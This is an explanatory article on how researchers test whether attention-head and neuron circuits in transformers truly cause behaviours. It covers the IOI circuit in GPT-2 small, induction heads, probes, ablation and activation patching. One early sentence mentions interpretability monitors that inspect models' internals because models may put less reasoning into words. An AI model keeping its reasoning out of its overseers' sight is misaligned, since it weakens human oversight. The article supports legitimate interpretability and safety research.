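# Validating attention-head and neuron circuits in transformers against spurious correlations

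## What a circuit is, and how a coincidence can look like one

A circuit is a subset of a neural network's parts that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that examines the internals of trained networks to work out how they compute their outputs. In a transformer, the design that underlies today's large language models, the parts are usually attention heads or neurons. A typical claim is that about two dozen heads make the model choose the right name at the end of a sentence. Such a claim can be wrong even when the measurements behind it are correct, because a part can be active whenever the behaviour occurs without helping to cause it. Such mistakes now matter for practical safety work too. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, describes a growing urgency to deploy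 monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly, because models may put less of their reasoning into words.

### Inside a transformer

Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019 that is tiny by today's standards. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) lists its dimensions as 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, vectors of 768 numbers, 3,072 neurons per layer and about 124 million parameters. The model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. At each position, it predicts the next token.

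The model first turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers that also encodes the token's position. This vector is the starting value of a running vector at that position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Every component reads from the stream and adds its output to it. Components can only add, but a later component can cancel an earlier one's output by adding its negative.

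Each layer begins with its attention heads, the only components that move information between positions. At each position a head computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones. The weights sum to one, and they are what researchers mean when they talk about where a head looks, or what it attends to. The head then takes a compressed version of the residual stream at every position (64 numbers in GPT-2 small), averages these according to the weights, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. In symbols:

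output at position i = W_O · Σ_j A(i, j) · W_V · x_j

x_j is the residual stream at position j, A(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j, and W_V and W_O are matrices fixed by training. Two other matrices determine A, so, as Elhage and colleagues point out, where a head attends is separable from what it copies. A head can attend strongly to a word and then write something that makes that word less likely.

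The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer comes after the heads and processes each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, multiplies its own fixed vector by the result, and adds that to the stream. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons but only 144 heads.

The model multiplies the final residual stream by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. Since the final residual stream is a sum, researchers can work out how much each component contributed to a given token's logit, although a rescaling step called layer normalisation complicates the calculation.

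### Mary, John and the drink

The best-known circuit in GPT-2 small comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied a task they named indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". John is the subject of the last clause and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. Wang and colleagues proposed that the model gets there by a simple algorithm:

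1. Identify all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The algorithm depends entirely on repetition, not on stores, drinks or the meaning of giving, so it can be tested by changing which names repeat. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated the other name, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. The model then scored the wrong name above the right one on 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. The extra length did not cause the increase, because inserting a sentence about John, the name already repeated, lowered the error rate to 0.4%.

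They measured performance by the logit difference, which for this sentence is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of d means that the model gives "Mary" e^d times the probability of "John", so a positive value favours "Mary". Over 100,000 prompts the average difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3% of them. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because the model also gives weight to continuations that are neither name. The logit difference is unaffected by those continuations and by any component that raises both names' logits equally, for example by signalling that some name comes next, so it isolates the choice between the two names.

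The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred before. Four others, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject), use this information to steer later heads away from John. The three name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so the name movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0.

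More formally, Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges carry one component's output to another's input. A circuit is a subset of the components or edges that researchers think is responsible for a given behaviour, and the rest of the model is its complement. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, an average or a value from another prompt. Researchers ablate a component to see whether the behaviour gets worse without it, or ablate the whole complement to see whether the circuit can produce the behaviour alone.

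### Correlation, cause and specialisation

"Head 9.9 is a name mover" can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence. It can mean that the head's activity correlates with the behaviour, as when name movers put most of their attention, on average, on the name the model should predict. It can mean that the head causes the behaviour, so that interfering with it changes the logit difference. Or it can mean that the head is specialised for the behaviour, and contributes to IOI in a way it does not contribute to other tasks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls moving from one of these meanings to another an "estimand/claim mismatch", because the quantity measured isn't the one the claim is about.

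A component can correlate with a model's behavior without causing it, even in very small models. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found an unusually clear case in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 transformers of one to three layers to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, or failed on both counts. A model could therefore learn to count or learn to check the nesting, and only unfamiliar strings such as "))((" would show which. Two types of attention head, both of which tracked the points in a string where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones, were equally good signs that a model had learned the nesting rule.

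Li and colleagues then ablated the attention patterns, forcing the heads to spread their attention evenly. Accuracy on the unfamiliar strings fell, as expected, in models with one type of head, but it rose in models with the other type, where the heads had been interfering with the rule they accompanied. Either type of head still helps to predict how a model will treat strings it has never seen, so Li and colleagues do not dismiss the correlation, but it does not show what the head does. Their ablations also show that a causal claim holds for particular inputs, since the same intervention reduced accuracy by only 0.6% on average on strings like those in training.

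A head can also pass the causal test without being specialised for the task. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on repeated strings of random tokens, with no indirect object, most of the name movers and related heads still affected the score of the correct next token. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two circuits in GPT-2 medium, a larger model of the same family. One was the IOI circuit, and the other was for a task in which the model reads that there is a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table and must give the colour of the pencil. The two circuits shared 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. Merullo and colleagues see this as encouraging evidence of a general mechanism for picking one item from a list in the text, and they note that a circuit for comparing numbers has almost nothing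 in common with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. But the overlap does mean that an "IOI head" is a head found using the IOI task, and not necessarily one specific to it.

Lack of specialisation may be normal for components as large as a head. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the damage to a task from ablating its own circuit with that from ablating the circuits of five other tasks. There was no gap for circuits made of whole components, but for circuits made of single neurons the gap averaged 29.7% of baseline accuracy. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports an intermediate case. Ablating five chosen heads, out of 144, hurt a copying task more than ablating arbitrary heads did, and the effect held on fresh prompts. Ablating the five also hurt copying more than arithmetic, but about 8% of random choices of heads would have shown a contrast at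 least that large (p = 0.078), which misses the usual 5% threshold.

### How a correlation misleads

A component can track a behaviour because something earlier in the network drives both. Xu (2026) points out in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* that heads that become active together may jointly implement a function, or they may only share an upstream driver and contribute little to the output. The IOI circuit contains a likely example. Wang and colleagues identified eight backup name movers, heads that do little of the copying while the regular name movers are intact. Four of them have attention patterns much like those of the regular name movers. The S-inhibition heads steer the regular name movers towards Mary, and the same signal presumably reaches the backups. Someone looking only at the attention patterns would credit both groups with the answer.

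The prompts themselves can create a correlation. Suppose that every IOI prompt began "When Mary and John" and the right answer was always the first name. A head that simply copied the first name would then look exactly like a head that finds the indirect object. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by writing their 15 templates in both orders, so that copying the first name succeeds only half the time, and by drawing the names at random from a list of 100. This precaution was important because the circuit relies heavily on position. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with their output from a prompt that swapped the first two names but kept John as the giver. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, and the model now favoured John. Those heads pass on mainly the position of the first "John", and to a lesser degree the name itself. Even so, shuffling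 names and order removes only the regularities that the researchers thought of. In all 15 templates, one person still gives something or speaks to the other, and the recipient's name comes last.

A correlation can also arise by chance. If a researcher checks all 144 heads for a correlation with the position of the right name, and counts anything with p below 0.05, about seven heads will pass even if none has any real connection with it. Among the 36,864 neurons, the expected number of false hits is over 1,800. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper describes a similar experiment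 on BERT, an older language model, with its weights set at random. When the model was given 300 film reviews from IMDb, parts of its activity had a statistically significant correlation with whether a review was positive, although the model had learned nothing.

The Bonferroni correction addresses that error by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. For the 144 heads, it would require p below about 0.00035, and the BERT correlations are too weak to meet that threshold. The paper calls this the easy case. A network with random weights still carries information about its input from layer to layer, so some of its activity will track the input far better than would be expected by chance, and no correction for the number of tests will remove that correlation.

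Finally, a component may have a real effect that the rest of the network cancels. The name movers push the score of "Mary" up. Two later heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to Mary but push her score down. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers and speculate that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. A researcher who added up only the name movers' contributions would overestimate how far they move the final answer. Ablating some heads also changes what the others contribute. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the backups took over, the negative heads pushed the score down less, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

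In the extreme case, removing such components improves the model. Xu searched for groups of co-active heads in OLMoE, a model that routes each token to a few of its many specialised sub-networks. One group differed from random groupings by three standard deviations, a solid finding by the usual statistical standards, but the model's predictions improved when Xu ablated it.

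## What attention patterns and activations can show

Researchers usually begin the search for a circuit by measuring the model without changing it. They run it on a set of prompts, record where each head attends and what it writes, and keep the heads whose measurements fit a hypothesis. For neurons, they usually list the texts that activate each one most. These measurements take little enough compute to cover every head in a model, but they only identify candidates, and some convincing candidates turn out not to matter to the behavior being studied.

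### Where a head attends and what it writes

The simplest score is a head's average attention to a position chosen in advance. For the IOI task, the natural choice is attention to the indirect object from the end of the prompt, where the model must predict a name. Wang and colleagues found that the name movers put an average weight of 0.59 on the indirect object. This score does not show what a head does with the name, since the negative name movers also attend to the indirect object but make the right answer less likely.

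What a head writes needs a separate measurement. A token's logit is the dot product of the final residual stream with a fixed vector for that token, and the same product with a single head's output gives the head's direct contribution:

direct contribution to name N = h(x) · W_U[N]

A name mover head's direct contribution to a name N is the dot product of h(x), the head's output at the last position, and W_U[N], the name's unembedding vector. On 500 samples, Wang and colleagues found a correlation above 0.81 between the head's attention to a name and this contribution. The dot product leaves out the final layer normalisation, so its scale is not quite right, but approximate corrections gave similar correlations.

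The correlation between a head's attention to a name and how much of that name it adds to the output is weaker evidence than it seems. A head's output is an attention-weighted sum of what it takes from each position, so if its matrices copy names, more attention to "Mary" necessarily adds more of "Mary" to the output. Four of the backup name movers, which normally do little of the copying, show a similar correlation. A head's direct contribution to the output also omits its effects through later heads, such as the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers.

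Wang and colleagues also tested whether the name movers copy names in general. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's W_V and W_O matrices, and converted the result to logits. This simulates a head that gives the name its full attention. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name's logit was among the five highest. All three name movers scored above 95%, against under 20% for an average head. With the sign of the output reversed, the negative name movers scored 98%, against 12% for an average head. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) uses a copying score based on eigenvalues instead. Positive eigenvalues mean that attending to a token raises that token's logit, and an ideal copying head scores 1. Both scores measure what a head would write if it attended to a token,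 but they don't show that it does attend to that token in a real prompt, or that the model's answer depends on it.

Wang and colleagues first identified the name movers through an intervention, not from these scores. They replaced each head's direct contribution with its contribution on a prompt containing three unrelated names. They then used attention and copying to explain heads that they already knew mattered. A researcher who starts from the attention pattern does not yet know whether the head matters.

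### "Attention is not explanation"

The dispute over whether attention weights explain a prediction predates research on transformer circuits. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. Attention correlated only modestly with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the output and the effect of leaving the word out. They also changed the weights directly. For one negative film review, the original weights pointed to "waste" as the reason for the prediction, but weights that pointed to "was" gave practically the same prediction. Randomly shuffling that review's weights typically changed the output by only 0.006.

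In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each text, independently of the trained parameters that compute them, so no actual model had produced the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to make the same predictions while attending differently. They partly succeeded, which they concede should worry anyone who treats attention as the one true explanation. But the alternative weights were less informative when used to guide a simpler classifier of film reviews, which reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.700, against 0.905 with ordinary attention weights. They also introduced a baseline that replaces learned attention with equal weights on every word. On one news dataset this lowered the score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so learned attention could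 explain almost none of the model's performance there. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) took a middle position, concluding that attention is a noisy guide to the importance of inputs.

Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent layers caused the problem, because those layers mix information from many words into each position before attention is applied. A transformer's earlier layers also mix information across positions, so a later head that attends to the position of "Mary" may be using information other than the name.

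### Induction heads on random tokens

Researchers can remove many of the cues in ordinary text by using random tokens. An induction head continues repeated sequences: if B followed A earlier in the text, the head helps the model predict B when A appears again. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define such heads by their behaviour on a random sequence that repeats. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token last time (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying). No grammar or common phrase connects random tokens, so only the repetition can guide the head. For a sequence of n tokens followed by an exact copy, the calculation is:

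prefix-matching score = (1/n) · Σ_i A(n + i, i + 1)

When a sequence of n tokens is followed by a copy of itself, A(n + i, i + 1) is the attention from a token in the copy to the token that followed its first occurrence. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, set n to 50 and average this score over 1,000 sequences. A head that always puts all its attention on the right token scores 1. With a similar test, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or higher, and some reach 0.98.

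A high score on random tokens does not establish what a head does in ordinary text. Two heads in the IOI circuit, 5.5 and 6.9, have two of the five highest scores in GPT-2 small. In the circuit, they help to signal where "John" first occurred, but Wang and colleagues did not work out how. The tests can also miss a head. Head 0.10 attends to the earlier occurrence of a repeated name in ordinary text, but it does not stand out on random tokens in the equivalent test for attention to duplicates.

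Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. Induction heads form during training just as this ability rises sharply. The researchers also ablated heads in small models, but for large models they relied mainly on correlations, which they warned could be confounded. Yin and Steinhardt later studied how models learn tasks from ten examples in the prompt and found a likely confounder in function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. The top 2% of heads by function vector score hardly overlap with the top 2% by induction score, but each group typically ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other's score. Ablating the top induction heads lowered accuracy more than ablating random heads did. But when Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function vector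 heads, ablating induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as ablating random heads in models above 1 billion parameters.

Training can increase induction activity without making the model depend more on its induction heads. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added repeated random snippets to the training text of models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters. The snippets reliably increased induction activity but did not consistently improve in-context learning. Ablating the top 2% of induction heads in each layer did proportionally the most damage to the models trained on natural text alone.

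### Probes and control tasks

Researchers use probes to find out what information a model's activations contain. A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations to predict a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun. High accuracy may mean that the activations represent the property, or that the probe identified individual words and memorised their labels.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure the second possibility. They randomly assigned each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe has to memorise each word's tag to do this control task. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

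On ELMo, a language model that predates today's transformers, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Their selectivities were therefore 26.0 and 4.5 points, despite nearly equal accuracy on the real tags. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised the second probe's selectivity to 16.6 points while barely reducing its accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's small lead may therefore come from making individual words easier to recognise.

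Critics have questioned the design of the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same tag in the control task, which makes the task trivial in a way that language is not. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. By that measure it was the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that activations cannot themselves help with a random task.

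Control tasks remain a standard check, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as the baseline for probes. A control works best when it matches the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would succeed when copied into another run. Activations early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the success labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat it, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

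Even a highly selective probe does not show that the model uses the information it decodes. Researchers train the probe separately from the model, so the probe may detect information that no later component uses.

### Testing the signals by ablation

Xu tested directly whether heads that look like a circuit also affect the model's behavior. The study used three models that apply about a billion parameters to each token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are dense, so every token passes through all their weights. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its many sub-networks.

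For each of 2,000 inputs, Xu recorded every head's largest attention weight, whatever token it fell on, and counted the head as active if that weight exceeded the head's own median. Xu then used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each pair of heads tended to be active together, given the activity of all the others, and grouped the heads with a clustering algorithm. For each test, Xu chose one cluster, favouring clusters that were well separated from the rest and whose heads shared a label from an earlier classification of where they attend. The clustering itself did not use these labels.

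Xu then set the outputs of the cluster's heads to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing five random sets of heads of the same size. To pass the test, zeroing the cluster had to raise the loss (the model's average prediction error) and lower both the accuracy and the logit of the correct token. At least one of these changes also had to be clearly outside the range produced by the random sets. In the table, z is the number of standard deviations between the cluster's effect and the average random effect.

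| Model and text | Heads | Change in loss | z, loss | z, accuracy | z, target logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +1.83 | −1.97 | −2.68 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +2.05 | −1.16 | −2.06 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | +36.4 | −50.6 | −50.9 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | +1.95 | −9.9 | −52.5 |
| OLMoE, natural (one routing group) | 22 | −0.65 | −5.64 | −0.22 | −2.97 |

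All four tests in dense models passed, but they are not equally convincing. The synthetic text was meant to exercise induction, but OLMo predicted the right token on only 1.0% of those prompts before any ablation. Its loss was 9.47, compared with about 10.8 for a model that gives about 50,000 tokens equal probability, so it had little skill to lose. Ablating five heads in the first layer did as much damage as ablating all 16, which impresses Xu, but the ablation raised the loss to 11.3. That is worse than giving every token equal probability, so losing a skill cannot be the only cause. Xu calls the Pythia result on synthetic text a weak pass, because 25 heads spread over seven layers are too diffuse to count as a circuit in the usual sense.

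On natural text, the ablations cut accuracy substantially, from 27.8% to 10.4% in OLMo and from 27.9% to 21.1% in Pythia. The comparison with random heads may overstate the clusters' importance, though, because the clusters lay in the first two layers of OLMo and the first four of Pythia, while the stated procedure draws random heads from anywhere in the model. For the synthetic tests, Xu took the random heads from the same layers as the cluster. Five random sets are also too few to convert a z of 50 into a precise probability.

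OLMoE failed, although the statistical evidence for its cluster was good. Clustering the heads on all the natural text recovered almost none of the earlier head labels. Agreement was 0.006, compared with 0.350 in Pythia, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Xu suspected that different routes through the sub-networks were blurring the pattern, so he divided the inputs into four groups by route and clustered the heads again within each. Agreement in one group rose to 0.191. Ten random divisions of the same inputs gave an average best score of 0.085 and a maximum of 0.151. The result from dividing by route was 3.05 standard deviations above the random average.

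Ablating a 22-head cluster from that group nevertheless lowered the loss, by 0.65 on the group's own inputs and by 1.25 on all the others. Random ablations lowered it by only 0.08 and 0.20. Xu interprets this to mean that the heads mostly add noise, and add less of it on the inputs where the clustering found them. The result comes from one mixture-of-experts model and one way of dividing the inputs, and Xu notes that a gentler ablation than zeroing outputs might change it.

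### Why the three measures disagreed

Ablating the Pythia cluster on natural text barely changed the loss but sharply reduced the target logit. The formula for the loss on a single prediction shows how this can happen:

loss = log Σ_v exp(z_v) − z_target

The loss is the log of the summed exponentials of all the vocabulary's logits, minus the target logit. After ablation, the average target logit fell by 3.00 and the loss rose by 0.05, so the first term must have fallen by 2.95. The logits of competing tokens therefore fell too, and the probability of the correct token hardly changed on average. Xu interprets this as redundancy, with later layers partly reconstructing what the ablated heads supplied. A shift common to all the logits would produce the same numbers without any reconstruction.

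The same arithmetic explains the OLMoE result, where the target logit fell by 1.52 on the routing group's inputs. Xu counts this as a change in the wrong direction, although a fall is damage by the study's own criterion. The loss still improved because the competing logits fell further. Xu recommends the target logit as the main indicator, but it can change a lot while the probabilities barely move. The logit difference avoids this problem because any shift common to both names cancels out.

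Accuracy differs from both because it depends only on which token ranks first. In Pythia, the correct token no longer ranked first on some prompts, while smaller errors on others may have kept the average loss steady. The z-scores also depend on how much the effects of the random sets vary. OLMo's loss rose less on natural text than on synthetic text (1.44 against 1.85), but its z-score was higher (36.4 against 1.83), largely because the random effects had a smaller standard deviation (0.043 against 0.69).

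### Attention patterns during training

Xu also took heads with a clear attention pattern in the finished model and ablated them at earlier stages of training. One set attends to the first token of the text. After OLMo had trained on 2 billion tokens, the ratio of these heads' attention to the first token to their attention to a comparison position was only 0.6, far below the 30 that Xu required to classify a head. Ablating them still reduced accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than ablating random heads, though the effect on loss was unremarkable (z = 0.4). The first-token heads in Pythia also mattered after 2 billion tokens, when the ratio was 3.1.

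After 1 billion tokens of training, the heads in Pythia that attend to the previous token already had a ratio of 74, but ablating them improved the loss relative to random ablations (z = −5.4) and did not hurt accuracy. These heads also had a high participation ratio, which researchers use as a sign that a head's output depends on the content of the text. In OLMoE, the first-token ratio rose from about 30 to 187 between 419 and 838 billion tokens of training, but ablation hurt accuracy almost equally at both points (z = −6.1 and −5.8).

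Xu concludes that a head's attention pattern and its function can develop separately. The previous-token heads support this well, since they had a sharp pattern but no measurable use. The first-token heads are harder to interpret, because Xu selected them by what they did at the end of training. The early ablations show that these heads were already useful, but they may have had a different function then.

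## Testing cause by ablation and patching

Setting a head's output to zero, as Xu did, removes everything the head contributes. Activation patching tests more selectively whether a component causes a behaviour. It replaces the component's output with its output on a second prompt. If the two prompts differ in only one respect, only information about that difference can change the answer.

### One patch, step by step

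Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use IOI prompts that make a simple example. The clean prompt is the sentence about Mary and John at the store, with a bottle of milk in place of the drink. The counterfactual prompt changes the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally". Testing one head on this pair takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". In GPT-2 small it averages 3.80.
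2. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt, record the logit difference and save the head's output. "John" no longer repeats, so the model has little reason to prefer either name, and the average difference is 0.03.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the head's output with the saved one. Later layers compute their outputs as usual from the altered residual stream. Record the new logit difference.

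Dividing the change by the gap between the first two runs puts it on a common scale:

normalised effect = (clean − patched) / (clean − counterfactual)

Suppose the patched run gives a logit difference of 2.80. The effect is then (3.80 − 2.80) / (3.80 − 0.03), or about 0.27, so replacing this one head moved the model 27% of the way to its counterfactual behaviour. A patched value of 4.55 would give −0.20, meaning the head had been suppressing the right answer, as the negative name movers do. With many pairs, averaging the logit differences before dividing is safer, because a pair with almost equal clean and counterfactual values can produce a very large ratio.

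The same effect can mean different things on different tasks. Hanna and colleagues also used prompts such as "Tirana, the capital of", and replaced the capital with another, such as Brasilia, in the counterfactual. The counterfactual has its own answer, so the average logit difference goes from 6.12 on the original prompts to −6.72 on the counterfactuals. An effect of 0.5 would leave the two countries' logits almost equal, with an average difference of −0.30. On the IOI pairs, the same effect would leave a difference of about 1.9, which still favours "Mary" by nearly 7 to 1.

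### What to put in the component's place

Researchers use four main kinds of replacement.

| Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves | Distance from normal activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | The component's whole output | Nothing | Often large, since the component may never output zero |
| Mean over a set of prompts | Whatever varies across the set | Whatever is constant across the set | Usually smaller, but no single prompt may produce the average |
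| Output from another prompt (resampling) | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Whatever the two prompts share | A real output, in an unusual combination with the rest of the run |
| Gaussian noise added to the prompt's embeddings | Information about the words, depending on the strength of the noise | Whatever the noise is too weak to hide | The model starts from vectors that no text produces |

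Wang and colleagues tried zero ablation and found the results noisy. They point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. If a head always adds 5 in some direction, plus or minus 1 depending on the name, setting its output to zero removes the 5 along with the information about the name, while mean ablation removes only the information. They therefore used mean ablation and computed the means separately for each sentence template, because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

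Mean activations can also be unrealistic. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer outputs from another prompt, citing an argument by Chan and colleagues that zeros and means both take the model too far from activations that can occur. Hanna and colleagues consider means a reasonable alternative in practice. Gaussian noise doesn't require writing a second prompt, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that it is sensitive to the noise level. The model can still recover the right answer when the noise is slightly below the level used in the study that popularised the method.

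Replacing activations with zeros is sometimes the best choice. Conmy and colleagues also tested their search method on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, where the correct circuit is certain. The method recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but gave poor results when it used activations from other prompts.

### Choosing the counterfactual prompt

For their ablations, Wang and colleagues averaged activations over prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". These prompts have the same grammar as the IOI sentences but no repeated name, and so no single right answer. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so averages over those prompts would have retained the signal that a name was repeated, even though they mixed different names together. Ablating a head that signals "some name has occurred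 twice" would then have left most of its output intact, and the head would have looked unimportant. Averaging over the three-name prompts avoids this problem, but it still misses a head that signals "a person's name comes next", because that head's output would be much the same on both kinds of prompt.

Wang and colleagues' experiments on the four S-inhibition heads show how much the choice matters. To separate the two kinds of information that these heads pass on, position and name, the researchers patched in the heads' outputs from several altered versions of each prompt and measured the average logit difference:

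| Repeated name in the altered prompt | Position of its first occurrence unchanged | Position swapped with the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the original | 3.55 (no change) | −0.99 |
| A random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A researcher who changed only the names to random ones would have measured a drop of 1.10 and concluded that these heads make a modest contribution. Reversing both kinds of information makes the model favour "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". The six results fit a simple sum:

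logit difference ≈ 2.31 · position + 0.99 · name

Each variable is 1 for the original information, −1 for the reverse, and 0 for a random name. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference. Position here means relative position, since patching in outputs from prompts with a longer opening barely changed the logit difference (3.57 against 3.56).

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue that the counterfactual prompt largely defines the task. If it replaces a name with a random one, the experiment studies how the model prefers the right name to a random one, not how it produces the right name in general. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that matched pairs of prompts are feasible for tasks built from templates, such as IOI, but much harder to write for natural text or multi-step behaviour.

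### Breaking a clean run and repairing a counterfactual one

The three runs above break a clean run by inserting a counterfactual output, which is often called noising. In denoising, researchers instead insert an output from the clean run into a run on the counterfactual prompt and see whether the right answer returns. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it.

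Patching in the two directions can identify different components. Suppose heads A and B each detect a different clue, and a later component raises the logit difference from 0 to 4 when both clues are detected (an AND circuit) or when at least one is (an OR circuit).

| Experiment | Logit difference, AND | Logit difference, OR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, no patch | 4 | 4 |
| Clean run, A broken | 0 | 4 |
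| Clean run, A and B broken | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual run, no patch | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual run, A repaired | 0 | 4 |
| Counterfactual run, A and B repaired | 4 | 4 |

In the AND circuit, breaking either head destroys the answer, so testing the heads one at a time finds both. Repairing only one has no effect because the other still has its counterfactual output. In the OR circuit, breaking one head has no effect because the other is enough, but repairing either restores the answer. A researcher who patches single heads in only one direction will miss both heads in one of the two circuits. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that heads that depend on one another behave like an AND, while redundant heads, such as the backup name movers, behave like an OR.

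Patching a late component's clean output into a corrupted run can also hide the earlier components it depends on. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's invented examples, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and predicts "Prize". Inserting the neuron's clean output into a run on random words is enough to restore "Prize", because that output already includes the head's contribution. Inserting the head's clean output is not enough, because "Peace" is still missing. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run finds the head, the neuron and both words.

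When the metric is a logit difference, a patch that merely damages the model can also look like a partial repair. The model often gives the wrong answer a high probability in the counterfactual run, and damage lowers that answer's score. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the scores of the two answers separately.

### Paths and edges

Patching a head can affect every later component, so the result does not show how the head influenced the answer. Head A might act only through head B. Or A might act on the answer directly while B reads A's output and amplifies or cancels it. Ordinary patching cannot distinguish these cases. Path patching can, because it changes what one component (the receiver) gets from another (the sender) without letting the change travel through other heads. Wang and colleagues do it as follows:

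1. Run both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the clean prompt with the sender's counterfactual output, and hold every other head at its clean output. The MLP layers recompute. Save the input that the receiver would get.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, replace only the receiver's input with the saved one, and let everything after it compute normally. Record the logit difference.

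Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's final output, first patching paths into it to find the name movers. They then had to choose which input to the name movers to patch: the queries and keys, which together determine where a head attends, or the values, which it copies. Patching paths into the name movers' queries revealed the four S-inhibition heads. Patching paths into the S-inhibition heads' values revealed four more heads. Two of these attend from the second "John" to the first, and the other two attend to the token after the first "John".

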